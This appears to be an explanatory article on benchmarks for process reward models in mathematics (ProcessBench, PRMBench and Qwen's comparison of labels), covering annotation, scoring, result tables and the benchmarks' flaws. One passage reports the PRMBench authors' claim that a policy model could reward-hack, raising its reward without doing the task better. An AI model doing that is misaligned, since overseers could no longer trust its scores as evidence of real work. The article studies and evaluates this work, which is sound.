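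Discarding the disputed solutions probably made the benchmark easier. A correct solution has only one right label, −1, but experts who all see an error can still disagree about where it starts. The discarded solutions therefore probably include many whose first error is hard to place. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that discarding them could bias the mix of problems, but add that some may have been too hard for their annotators. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), a later benchmark for logical and scientific reasoning, annotators instead saw one another's conflicting labels and reasons, and could change their minds or argue back. This can keep difficult cases in the benchmark, but the final votes are no longer independent.

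### Right answers with a flawed step

The annotation also produced a finding about the policy models. Among solutions with a right final answer, the share with at least one wrong step rose steeply with difficulty:

| Subset | Right answers checked | With a flawed step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | **51.8%** |

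In 2022, DeepMind observed that wrong reasoning seldom leads to a right answer in mathematics. This holds for grade-school problems but not for Olympiad problems. The share of right answers reached through wrong reasoning rose with difficulty for every policy model tested, and no single model was notably worse than the rest.

This is a problem for any label that depends on final answers. All 259 of those Omni-MATH solutions would be labelled correct in an ORM's training data, and Monte Carlo labelling would count a continuation with the same kind of flaw as a success. This would rarely matter on GSM8K, where Math-Shepherd checked its labels by hand.

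The team mixed solutions from many models and chose them partly for balance, so the percentages are not error rates for any particular model. If discarding removed more flawed solutions than sound ones, as the agreement figures suggest, the true shares were higher. The percentages also describe models from 2024 that mostly answered without long reasoning. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) estimated that 7.0% of the solutions in a newer synthetic dataset were false positives, meaning right answers with flawed reasoning. They applied their own verification model to summaries of the solutions, and the problems were different, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much models improved.

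### How the scoring works

Zheng and colleagues compute two accuracies for each subset. The first is the share of solutions with an error for which the model names the exact step. The second is the share of fully correct solutions for which it returns −1. The ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{acc}_{\text{error}} \times \text{acc}_{\text{correct}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{error}} + \text{acc}_{\text{correct}}}$$

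Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, the PRM that the team trained on OpenAI's human labels, found the first error in 48.0% of the faulty MATH solutions and accepted 90.1% of the correct ones. Its score is

$$\frac{2 \times 48.0 \times 90.1}{48.0 + 90.1} = \frac{8649.6}{138.1} = 62.6$$

A plain average would give 69.1. The harmonic mean is lower because it falls closer to the smaller number when the two differ. This matters most for a model that always returns −1, meaning it finds no errors. Such a model scores 0% on faulty solutions and 100% on correct ones, so its plain average would be 50, but its F1 is 0.

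Some real models come close to this. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct found 0.9% of the errors and accepted 98.3% of the correct solutions, while Skywork's 7B PRM found 14.0% and accepted 41.9%. A plain average of the two rates would put the Qwen model far ahead, 49.6 to 28.0, but the Skywork model leads on F1, 21.0 to 1.8.

The name F1 is slightly misleading. F1 usually combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds). Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, point out that ProcessBench replaces precision with accuracy on the other class, and they call the result "Balanced F1" to avoid confusion. The overall ProcessBench score is the simple average of the four subset scores, so GSM8K's 400 cases count as much as Omni-MATH's 1,000.

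A PRM scores steps, so testers need a rule for turning those scores into the location of the first error. The Math-Shepherd, RLHFlow and PRM800K models predict whether each step is correct, and ProcessBench took the first step that the PRM judged wrong. Skywork's models give each step a score but have no fixed cut-off for calling a step wrong. If a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the first error is the third step with a cut-off of 0.5, but the second with a cut-off of 0.7.

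For each Skywork model, ProcessBench uses the cut-off that gave the highest F1 on the GSM8K subset and applies it to all four subsets. This slightly inflates the models' GSM8K scores, because the same cases were used for tuning and testing, and may lower their scores on the other three subsets. The effect is small. Choosing the best cut-off separately for each subset would raise the average F1 from 36.4 to 38.6 for the 1.5B model and from 42.1 to 43.9 for the 7B model.

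### The results in December 2024

The team compared PRMs with critic models, which are general language models that receive the problem, the numbered steps and an instruction to find the earliest error. These are the F1 scores for all six PRMs and a selection of the critics:

| Model | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PRMs** | | | | | |
| RLHFlow 8B, DeepSeek data | 26.6 | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
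| RLHFlow 8B, Mistral data | 28.4 | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 31.5 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork 1.5B | 36.4 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| Skywork 7B | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | **56.5** | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| **Critic models** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 19.9 | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
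| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini | **87.9** | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The five PRMs that other groups had released scored well below the best critics, even though the PRMs were trained specifically to judge steps and the critics had only a prompt. One critic, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, scored more than twice as high as the best of these PRMs.

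Much of the gap comes from model size and from reasoning before answering. The six critics with 7 or 8 billion parameters had average scores between 5.1 and 32.6. Skywork's PRMs beat all six, and the other three PRMs beat all but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on PRM800K raised its average score from 19.9 as a critic to 56.5 as a PRM. In December 2024, step-level training clearly helped a small model, but a large general model or a reasoning model could score higher without it.

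The critics also used more computation. The team sampled eight critiques per case from each open-weight critic and took the most common answer, while GPT-4o and o1-mini answered once. QwQ, which the team describes as competitive with GPT-4o, depends on those eight attempts for its lead. With a single critique, generated by always choosing the most likely token, QwQ's average falls from 71.5 to 49.1, below both GPT-4o and the PRM800K model. That method can make reasoning models repeat themselves, so 49.1 may understate what one ordinary sample would achieve. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct falls only from 61.2 to 58.5.

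Every PRM in the table scored far lower on Olympiad problems than on GSM8K, and those from other groups dropped the most. They missed more errors and flagged more correct steps as wrong. RLHFlow's Mistral-data model accepted 99.0% of correct solutions on GSM8K but only 43.1% on OlympiadBench. Solution length explains very little of this drop, even though each extra step is another chance for a false alarm. Correct solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench, so at its GSM8K rate of false alarms per step, the model would still have accepted about 98% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions.

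The PRM800K model had a different weakness. On OlympiadBench, it accepted 87.3% of correct solutions but found the first error in only 35.7% of faulty ones, so a user could not take its acceptance of a solution as evidence that the solution was sound.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results of PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. The labels depend on how well one language model can finish a solution from a given step, so they may not carry over to other models' solutions. Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps also corrupt the labels. Both explanations fit these PRMs' steep drop in performance on harder problems. The PRM800K model's results suggest that human labels work better, especially since those labels cover only MATH problems and the model still did well on Olympiad ones. The team removed every ProcessBench problem from that model's training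 data.

However, this comparison can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the base models. The PRM800K model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is much stronger at mathematics than the Mistral and Llama models behind Math-Shepherd's and RLHFlow's PRMs. Skywork's 7B model has the same base as the PRM800K model and scored 14 points lower, but Kunlun has not disclosed its labels. The Qwen team published a controlled comparison of labels the following month.

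### Doubts about the labels

Zheng and colleagues warn that some labeled error locations may be wrong, particularly for Olympiad problems. Nobody appears to have published an independent re-annotation of the 3,400 cases. The closest evidence comes from researchers who tested their own models on ProcessBench and tried to explain the mismatches with the labels.

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to label the steps of ordinary written proofs. They trained one model on these labels and another on PRM800K, with the same base model and training recipe. The model trained on Lean-based labels did better on four of five benchmarks but worse on ProcessBench, where it scored 74.9 against the other model's 83.0. The researchers think most of this gap comes from different rules about missing justification. Their labels mark the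 first unjustified step as wrong even if its claim is true, whereas ProcessBench marks such a step wrong only when the missing justification affects the solution's validity.

They have some evidence for this. In a longer training run, they counted how often the model objected to a step before the one ProcessBench's experts had marked. The count rose from 158 to 236 and then to 379 as training on Lean-based labels continued. The training data changed partway through, so the trend doesn't prove the explanation. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say someone would have to check the early objections by hand, since some might be false alarms and others real gaps that the experts let pass.

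The same researchers tested four commercial models from 2026, which scored between 79.8 and 84.9, all below the 87.9 that Zheng and colleagues had reported for o1-mini in 2024. o1-mini was probably not better at checking mathematics than models released almost two years later. The two teams used different prompts, which may explain some of the difference. The rest may reflect disagreement with the experts' labels, in which case small differences near the top of the scale mean little.

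Wu and colleagues scored a strong model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, on ProcessBench under three rules. It was right in 84.4% of cases when it had to name the exact step, 89.8% when an adjacent step also counted, and 95.2% when it only had to detect that a faulty solution contained an error. So in about two-thirds of its failures under the exact rule, it detected an error but named a different step from the annotators. The annotators had also disagreed with each other about location, so some of these failures may be due more to the labels than to the model.

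### Whose mistakes the benchmark contains

Qwen and Llama models wrote all the solutions, about 69% of them by Qwen models, and another Qwen model set the boundaries between steps. This could favour PRMs built on Qwen models, which may have learned from similar solutions in a similar format. But this can't be the main reason for the PRM800K model's high score, because Skywork's 7B model has the same Qwen base and scored only 21.0 on Omni-MATH, while the PRM800K model scored 44.3.

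The age of the models that wrote ProcessBench's solutions is a bigger limitation. Pandit and colleagues rate these models as weak to medium in strength. Wu and colleagues argue that models without long reasoning make more elementary mistakes, while newer reasoning models make subtler ones. A PRM can therefore do well on ProcessBench and still miss errors that current policy models make.

Most of the problems also have a definite final answer that a program can grade. Pandit and colleagues count only 10.3% of the cases as open-ended, all of them from Omni-MATH. On the rest, a verifier can sometimes detect a faulty solution by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, though it must still find the faulty step. It can't do this with a proof, which has no final answer to compare.

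## PRMBench: nine kinds of step error

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) sorts step errors into nine categories and has 6,216 test cases with 83,456 step labels. ProcessBench's annotators did not record the type of each error, so its scores can't be used to tell whether a PRM spots false statements but overlooks missing conditions. Researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and three other universities released PRMBench on 8 January 2025, a month after ProcessBench.

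PRMBench requires a model to judge every step of a solution, not only locate the first error. Its solutions average 13.4 steps, of which about 2.1 are wrong, while those in ProcessBench average 7.1 steps.

### The nine categories

Each category is named after the quality that the faulty step lacks. The simplicity group covers steps that a solution doesn't need, the soundness group covers false statements, and the sensitivity group covers conditions and details that are easy to miss. The examples below for domain consistency and deception resistance are invented, and the others are shortened from the PRMBench team's.

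| Category | The fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simplicity** | | | |
| Non-redundancy | A step adds nothing | Works out 1.50 ÷ 1200 = 0.00125, then works it out again | 758 |
| Non-circular logic | The solution assumes its own conclusion | Assumes a pencil costs 29 cents, then confirms it | 758 |
| **Soundness** | | | |
| Empirical soundness | A step contradicts known facts | Adds a 10% fee that the problem never mentions | 757 |
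| Step consistency | Two steps contradict each other | Derives x² = x + 1, then substitutes x² = x − 1 | 758 |
| Domain consistency | A rule from elsewhere doesn't apply here | √−4 × √−9 = √36 = 6, using a rule for positive numbers | 757 |
| Confidence invariance | A false statement sounds certain | "After a closer look", 0.00125 × 1,000,000 is 12,500 | 757 |
| **Sensitivity** | | | |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | The solution ignores a condition | Solves (√(x − 3))² = 5 and keeps x = −2, though x can't be below 3 | 756 |
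| Deception resistance | A subtle change makes a step false | −2x > 6, so x > −3 | 750 |
| Multi-solution consistency | None: every step is correct | Solves the pencil problem in cents instead of dollars | 165 |

The categories overlap. By PRMBench's definitions, a misplaced rule and an overconfident falsehood are both special cases of a statement that contradicts known facts. The inequality in the table could equally be classified under empirical soundness. A small gap between a model's scores in two of these categories is therefore weak evidence of separate abilities.

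### How the team planted the errors

The team started from PRM800K solutions in which every step was correct. For each of the first eight categories, it gave GPT-4o a problem, its answer, a correct solution and a description of one type of error. GPT-4o returned an altered solution, a list of the steps that were now wrong, and a reason. It could add steps and change the problem. For multi-solution consistency, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote new solutions and the team removed the incorrect ones. The team also filtered out any case that lacked the required structure.

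Five volunteers, each with a bachelor's degree or equivalent, then checked 10% of the cases. They judged whether each alteration was a plausible mistake of the named type and whether it changed the solution. Over 92% of the checked cases passed the first test and over 98% passed the second. If that sample is representative, up to about 500 of the 6,216 cases may contain a faulty alteration. The volunteers did not label individual steps. The labels on altered steps come from GPT-4o's own list, whereas ProcessBench's labels come from experts.

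Some of the published examples have questionable labels. The team's code repository, *PRMBench* (2025), includes a circular-logic example in which three pencils and an eraser cost $1.24, and five pencils and an eraser cost $1.82. The altered solution assumes that a pencil costs 29 cents, uses the first total to get 37 cents for the eraser, and checks both prices against the second total. The labels mark the assumption and the next two steps as wrong, but the final check as correct. Yet this is a legitimate guess-and-check solution, because the two prices fit both totals and no other pair would.

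Another case asks for a product of four cosine terms. The altered solution detours through the formula for a sum of sines, and the labels mark eight steps in a row as wrong. One of the eight states the formula correctly, the next two apply it correctly, and a later one contains the correct observation that the detour doesn't help. The first false equation is in the fifth of the eight steps. Google's reasoning model Gemini-2.0-thinking marked three of the true steps as correct and lost credit for each. Two examples can't give an error rate for the whole benchmark, but they show that its labels can count a step as wrong because it is pointless, which most PRMs don't learn to do.

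Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, or just different. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of benchmarks for detecting false statements by language models, warns that synthetic data reflect the procedure that created the errors, so good results may not carry over to mistakes that models make on their own. In PRMBench, the wording of a step sometimes reveals the error, so a PRM could flag it without doing any algebra. A published example for step consistency contains the words "Incorrectly substitute", and the cosine solution ends by mentioning "the mistake".

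Planting errors let the team produce about 750 cases of each type, including types that might be rare in a natural sample. PRMBench is therefore better for comparing broad kinds of error, while ProcessBench better shows how often a PRM catches mistakes that policy models actually make.

### How PRMScore works

PRMScore averages two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct steps:

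$$\text{PRMScore} = 0.5 \times F1_{\text{wrong}} + 0.5 \times F1_{\text{correct}}$$

Unlike ProcessBench's F1, each of these is the usual harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Song and colleagues give no values for the weights and say only that they chose them to separate the models as much as possible. Equal weights reproduce their detailed results. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, for example, has F1 scores of 45.1 on wrong steps and 91.4 on correct ones, which average 68.25, and its reported PRMScore is 68.2. *MedPRMBench*, a 2026 benchmark for medical reasoning, also gives both weights as one half and attributes the definition to PRMBench.

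PRMScore is more lenient than ProcessBench's F1 because it is a plain average of the scores on correct and wrong steps. Only about 16% of PRMBench's steps are wrong, so a model that approves every step would score about 91 on correct steps and 0 on wrong ones, for a PRMScore of about 46. Tossing a coin for each step would score about 43.

By those figures, tossing a coin for each step would score below Math-Shepherd's 47.0, the lowest score in the main results. Song and colleagues conclude that some models do worse than random because they put random guessing at 50, assuming 50% accuracy on both kinds of step. A coin toss has that accuracy, but to score 50, a random guesser would have to flag about one step in six, close to the true rate.

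### The results

PRMBench tested 25 models, and the table shows 12 of them. The last two columns give the share of correct steps that each model approved and the share of wrong steps that it flagged.

| Model | PRMScore | Simplicity | Soundness | Sensitivity | Correct steps approved | Wrong steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | **83.8** | 81.0 | 84.3 | 86.0 | – | – |
| **Critic models** | | | | | | |
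| o1-mini | 68.8 | 64.6 | 72.1 | 75.5 | 86.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-thinking | 68.8 | 66.2 | 71.8 | 75.3 | 89.0% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.8 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 83.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 59.7 | 70.9 | 75.8 | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 66.0 | 62.7 | 67.3 | 75.4 | 82.3% | 57.2% |
| **PRMs** | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 54.6 | 73.9 | 77.0 | 93.8% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 52.1 | 71.0 | 75.5 | 95.4% | 30.6% |
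| Skywork 7B | 65.1 | 59.6 | 68.5 | 73.3 | 88.5% | 42.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 55.6 | 63.9 | 71.1 | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| RLHFlow 8B, Mistral data | 54.4 | 46.7 | 57.5 | 68.5 | 90.2% | 17.9% |
| RLHFlow 8B, DeepSeek data | 54.2 | 47.6 | 57.5 | 68.1 | 95.0% | 13.0% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 45.7 | 60.7 | 51.5% | 61.1% |

In Song and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored higher than GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-flash, and only 0.6 points below the two leaders. These scores don't support their claim that the best open PRMs fail to match proprietary general-purpose models. They may have written this before they added the two Qwen PRMs on 16 and 20 January, after the first release. The claim is true of the averages, which are 57.7 for the 14 PRMs and 67.6 for the four proprietary models.

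The ranking of the top models means little. To save money, the team ran o1-mini and the open-weight reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on only 394 cases. GPT-4o's 66.8 came from a prompt with two worked examples, and the model scored 68.1 without them.

The 72B PRM trails the leaders only because of the simplicity group. It scored higher than every other model tested on soundness and beat all four proprietary models on sensitivity. The simplicity comparison is uneven because the critics were prompted to give every step a separate redundancy score, while an ordinary PRM outputs one score that is meant to reflect correctness. In the non-redundancy category, GPT-4o flagged 70.4% of the steps labelled as wrong and the 72B PRM flagged 5.4%. Repeating a correct calculation doesn't make it wrong, so I would leave out the simplicity scores for a developer who only wants to know whether the mathematics is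 right.

The sensitivity averages also need adjusting, because a third of each comes from multi-solution consistency, where a model that approves everything gets full marks. Without that category, the 72B PRM falls from 77 to about 66, GPT-4o to 64, and o1-mini and Gemini-2.0-thinking to 63.

Every model had trouble detecting missing conditions. The 72B PRM flagged only 24.1% of the wrong steps in the prerequisite category, and GPT-4o flagged 34.7%. Such a step can follow from the line above it, so a model has to identify a restriction that the solution never mentions.

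The human score of 83.8 is a rough target. Three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or equivalent judged 450 cases. Each took three of the nine categories, so every category score depends on one person's judgement of 50 cases. The volunteers probably lost some points through their own mistakes and may have lost others by disagreeing with GPT-4o's labels, so a model that made no mathematical mistakes might also score below 100.

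### The bias toward approving steps

Song and colleagues report that PRMs tend to approve steps whether or not they are correct. Their clearest examples are ReasonEval-7B, an open model for judging reasoning steps, and RLHFlow's DeepSeek-data model. Both approved at least 95% of correct steps but flagged only 21.2% and 13.0% of wrong ones, respectively. On average, the 14 PRMs approved 82.4% of correct steps and flagged 35.5% of wrong ones. The proprietary models approved a similar share of correct steps on average (85.3%) but flagged more of the wrong ones (55.2%).

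Redundant steps account for some of this. RLHFlow's DeepSeek-data model flagged 1.2% of the steps labelled wrong in the non-redundancy category, but 33.5% of those in the confidence category.

The cut-off for calling a step wrong also matters. The paper reports two conflicting results for Skywork's 7B model. In the main results, the model approved 88.5% of correct steps, flagged 42.7% of wrong ones and had a PRMScore of 65.1. In the analysis of bias, it approved 30.1%, flagged 79.7% and scored 36.2. A change of cut-off would produce this kind of difference. If that is the cause, the tester's choice of cut-off can make the same model look lenient or harsh and move its PRMScore by almost 30 points.

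Math-Shepherd doesn't fit the pattern. It flagged 61.1% of wrong steps, the most of any PRM, but also marked almost half of the correct ones as wrong. Its Monte Carlo labels may explain this. Math-Shepherd learned from them to predict whether a solution can still reach the right answer, and after a real error that chance usually stays low, so it would keep giving low scores to later steps. PRMBench evidently counts many of those steps as correct, so Math-Shepherd would lose credit for them. The first error in a PRMBench case comes at step 7.8 on average, and if every later step counted as wrong, a case would have six or seven wrong steps instead of 2.1. Math-Shepherd's score of 86.1 on multi-solution consistency fits this explanation, because it implies that the model marked at least three-quarters of the steps in error-free solutions as correct. Those solutions came from a different model,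 though, so the comparison is loose.

RLHFlow's Mistral-data model missed most errors on PRMBench, yet on ProcessBench it rejected more than half of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. These findings are compatible because one false alarm is enough to reject a solution. A model that approves 91% of correct steps, independently of one another, would accept only about 44% of correct solutions as long as those in OlympiadBench. RLHFlow's model approved a similar share of correct steps on PRMBench, 90.2%.

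*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano, on about 200 soundness cases with the answer supplied. By contrast, this model rejected too many steps, flagging 78% of wrong ones but approving only 67% of correct ones. Its F1 scores of 39 on wrong steps and 79 on correct steps average 59, well below GPT-4o's 70.9 on soundness. The average is low because correct steps are much more common than wrong ones, so false alarms outnumber the errors it catches.

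### Whether training on PRM800K helps

PRMBench's source solutions come from both the training and test parts of PRM800K. If a PRM was trained on that dataset, its training data may include the original version of a test case, with every step marked correct. For this reason, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes all such models from its PRMBench comparison.

Familiarity with the original solutions might help a PRM recognise unaltered steps, or it might make the PRM approve an altered solution that looks like one it remembers. The available scores show no large advantage. Llemma-PRM800k-7B scored 52.0, and Llemma-MetaMath-7B, which was trained on a different dataset judging by its name, scored 50.5. The PRM800K version approved fewer correct steps (66.4% against 75.6%), although memorising solutions should have raised that figure.

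*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM called PathFinder on PRM800K alone. PathFinder scored 65.0 on PRMBench, level with Skywork's 7B model, although it led that model by 23 points on ProcessBench (65.2 to 42.1). If training on PRM800K gave a large advantage on PRMBench, PathFinder should have kept that lead. This is only weak evidence against such an advantage, since Skywork's training data are undisclosed and might include PRM800K. A much better check would compare each model's scores on PRMBench cases from the training part of PRM800K with its scores on cases from the test part.

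### PRMScore and best-of-8

Song and colleagues also asked whether the PRMs with high PRMScores are better at choosing answers. They sampled eight solutions per problem from QwQ-32B-Preview and had each PRM pick the one with the highest product of step scores. These are the average accuracies on MATH and OlympiadBench:

| PRM | PRMScore | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | **65.5** | 73.4 |
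| Skywork 7B | 65.1 | **75.1** |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 72.7 |
| MATHMinos-7B | 54.2 | 73.7 |
| RLHFlow 8B, DeepSeek data | 54.2 | 73.0 |
| Llemma-PRM800k-7B | 52.0 | 72.8 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 47.0 | 74.3 |

They measured agreement between the two rankings with Somers' D, which is the number of model pairs the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete reversal. The result was −0.05, so they concluded that step-level and outcome-level tests are inconsistent.

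Seven models make 21 pairs. The two rankings put ten of those pairs in the same order and eleven in opposite orders, which gives −1/21, or about −0.05. MATHMinos and RLHFlow's model have the same PRMScore to one decimal place, and the order of that pair decides whether the result is slightly negative or slightly positive. With seven models, two unrelated rankings would typically give values about 0.3 above or below zero by chance, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship.

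The paper's larger comparisons are inconclusive. Somers' D was +0.28 with 13 PRMs and two more benchmarks, still within the range of chance, and −0.15 with 13 critic models on 200 problems per benchmark.

There was also very little variation to predict, since the seven best-of-8 scores have a standard deviation of 0.81 points, compared with 6.40 for the PRMScores. Song and colleagues take the wider spread as a sign that PRMBench distinguishes models better, but the difference could equally mean that the choice of PRM hardly affected the answers.

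Majority voting also scored suspiciously low. It averaged 56.1%, far below all seven PRMs, although it is usually hard to beat. Even MetaMath-7B, a critic with a PRMScore of 49.7, picked right answers to 82.0% of the 200 MATH problems, compared with 68.0% for majority voting. A critic that can barely tell correct steps from wrong ones shouldn't win by 14 points. Picking one of QwQ's solutions at random might do about as well as using a critic, and the team's method of extracting or matching answers may have lowered the majority-voting score. The paper gives no random-choice baseline to check this. If the suspicion is right, these best-of-8 scores contain almost no information about the PRMs, and no measure of PRM quality would correlate with them.

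Song and colleagues also say that the mismatch exposes a potential for reward hacking, in which a policy model raises its reward without doing the task better. They did not train a policy model, so their experiment can't show this happening. Their main example, Math-Shepherd, is also a poor example of this, because its low PRMScore comes more from rejecting correct steps than from missing wrong ones. Best-of-N can hide that fault. If a PRM scores every candidate's steps too low by a similar amount, many steps fall below the cut-off and its PRMScore drops, but the best candidate can still rank first. The two tests may well measure different things, and Alibaba's Qwen team argued that they do in the same month, using other evidence.

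## Which labels teach a model to find errors: Qwen's comparison and filter

Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team first tried to build a better PRM by repeating Math-Shepherd's method on a much larger scale. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers and sampled six to eight solutions to each from their own 7- and 72-billion-parameter mathematics models. They based each step's Monte Carlo label on eight continuations from a model of the same size as the one that wrote the solution. They ended up with at least 3 million labelled solutions, about seven times as many as Math-Shepherd had.

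The team trained two 7-billion-parameter PRMs on this data, one with hard labels and one with soft labels. Both averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench. A PRM built from the same base model averaged 56.5 after training on only 264,000 examples from PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled dataset.

The Monte Carlo labels worked well on easy problems. On GSM8K, the hard-label model scored 77.0 and the PRM800K model 68.2. On the harder OlympiadBench, they scored 17.9 and 50.7 respectively.

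### Four sources of labels

The team compared the labels by training the same base model on four datasets. Math-Shepherd's public data and a new set of 860,000 solutions had Monte Carlo labels. The third dataset used the same 860,000 solutions with labels from an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the fourth was PRM800K.

The judge received a problem and a solution split into numbered paragraphs, but not the reference answer. Its prompt asked for a written check of each paragraph in order and told it to stop at the first error. These are the ProcessBench F1 scores of the resulting PRMs:

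| Labels | Examples | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen) | 860,000 | 40.1 | **74.0** | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | **56.5** | 68.2 | **62.6** | **50.7** | **44.3** |

Only the two rows with 860,000 examples isolate the effect of the labels. Replacing the Monte Carlo labels with the judge's raised the average by 6.4 points. It doubled the OlympiadBench score but lowered the GSM8K score by 13 points. PRM800K scored a further 10 points higher, but the accuracy of its labels may not be the only reason. Its solutions came from GPT-4, and OpenAI had mostly picked wrong ones that looked convincing, so the choice of solutions may also have helped.

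The rise from 28.9 to 40.1 may have come from the stronger models that wrote and continued Qwen's solutions. Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that more Monte Carlo data still improves a PRM. However, their failed first attempt scored 40.2 with at least 3 million solutions, almost the same as the 40.1 from 860,000, which suggests that the extra data did not help.

On hard problems, the two Monte Carlo models failed in opposite ways. This table gives the share of faulty solutions in which each PRM found the first error, and the share of correct solutions it accepted:

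| Labels | OlympiadBench: errors found | OlympiadBench: correct accepted | Omni-MATH: errors found | Omni-MATH: correct accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 7.4% | 93.8% | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen) | 12.7% | 41.3% | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| LLM judge | 24.7% | **97.1%** | 22.3% | **95.4%** |
| Human (PRM800K) | **35.7%** | 87.3% | **29.8%** | 86.3% |

The model trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted almost every solution. The one trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo data rejected 59% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions and still found few errors. Its tendency to flag correct steps probably lowered its score on faulty solutions too, since ProcessBench gives no credit for flagging a step before the first error.

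Two other groups have trained PRMs on Monte Carlo labels from Qwen models and found the same strictness. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) reports an average of 27.7. Its model found 10.7% of the errors on OlympiadBench and accepted 54.3% of the correct solutions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 30.4, and its model found 12.6% of the errors and accepted 60.1% of the correct solutions. The two groups used 80,000 and 128,000 solutions respectively, far fewer than Qwen.

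Lee and colleagues took their solutions from Math-Shepherd's dataset and relabelled them with a newer completer. Their model was strict, while a model trained on Math-Shepherd's own labels was lenient, which suggests that the new labels made the difference. The evidence is weak because they also changed the base model and chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on each dataset.

### PRMs and value models

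Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis is that Monte Carlo labels train a value model instead of a PRM. A PRM judges whether the current step is correct. A value model predicts the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. For a problem *x* with right answer *a*\* and steps *s*₁ to *s*ₜ, the value is

$$V^{\pi}(s_{1:t}) = P_{\pi}(\text{final answer} = a^* \mid x, s_{1:t})$$

where π is the model that finishes the solution. A soft Monte Carlo label is an estimate of this probability. It changes with π, while the correctness of a step does not.

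In the baker's problem, two of eight continuations reached the correct answer despite the wrong subtraction. A value model should score that step about 0.25, but a PRM should score it near 0, so the hard label of 1 is a false positive. The label of 0 for the correct but awkward conversion to 1.6 trays is a false negative. A stronger completer could turn that label into a 1 without any change to the step.

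This diagnosis explains the strict model's behaviour. If the completer rarely solves Olympiad problems, a value model should give low scores even to a correct partial solution to one. The diagnosis doesn't explain why the model trained on Math-Shepherd's data was so lenient, and Zhang and colleagues don't discuss that.

Zhang and colleagues think value models suit search better than PRMs do, because a search has to pick the path most likely to succeed. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as separate branches of process reward modelling. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out, some researchers define a PRM as a value function, so two models called PRMs may have been trained to predict different things.

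In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) checked where the label errors occur, and their findings fit the diagnosis. They used four completers to produce Monte Carlo labels for ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions, compared these with the experts' labels, and measured how often each completer solved each problem from scratch. Labels that put the first error too early came mostly from problems the completer rarely solved. With a strong Qwen completer, labels that put the first error too late came mostly from problems the completer usually solved, where it could repair a mistake.

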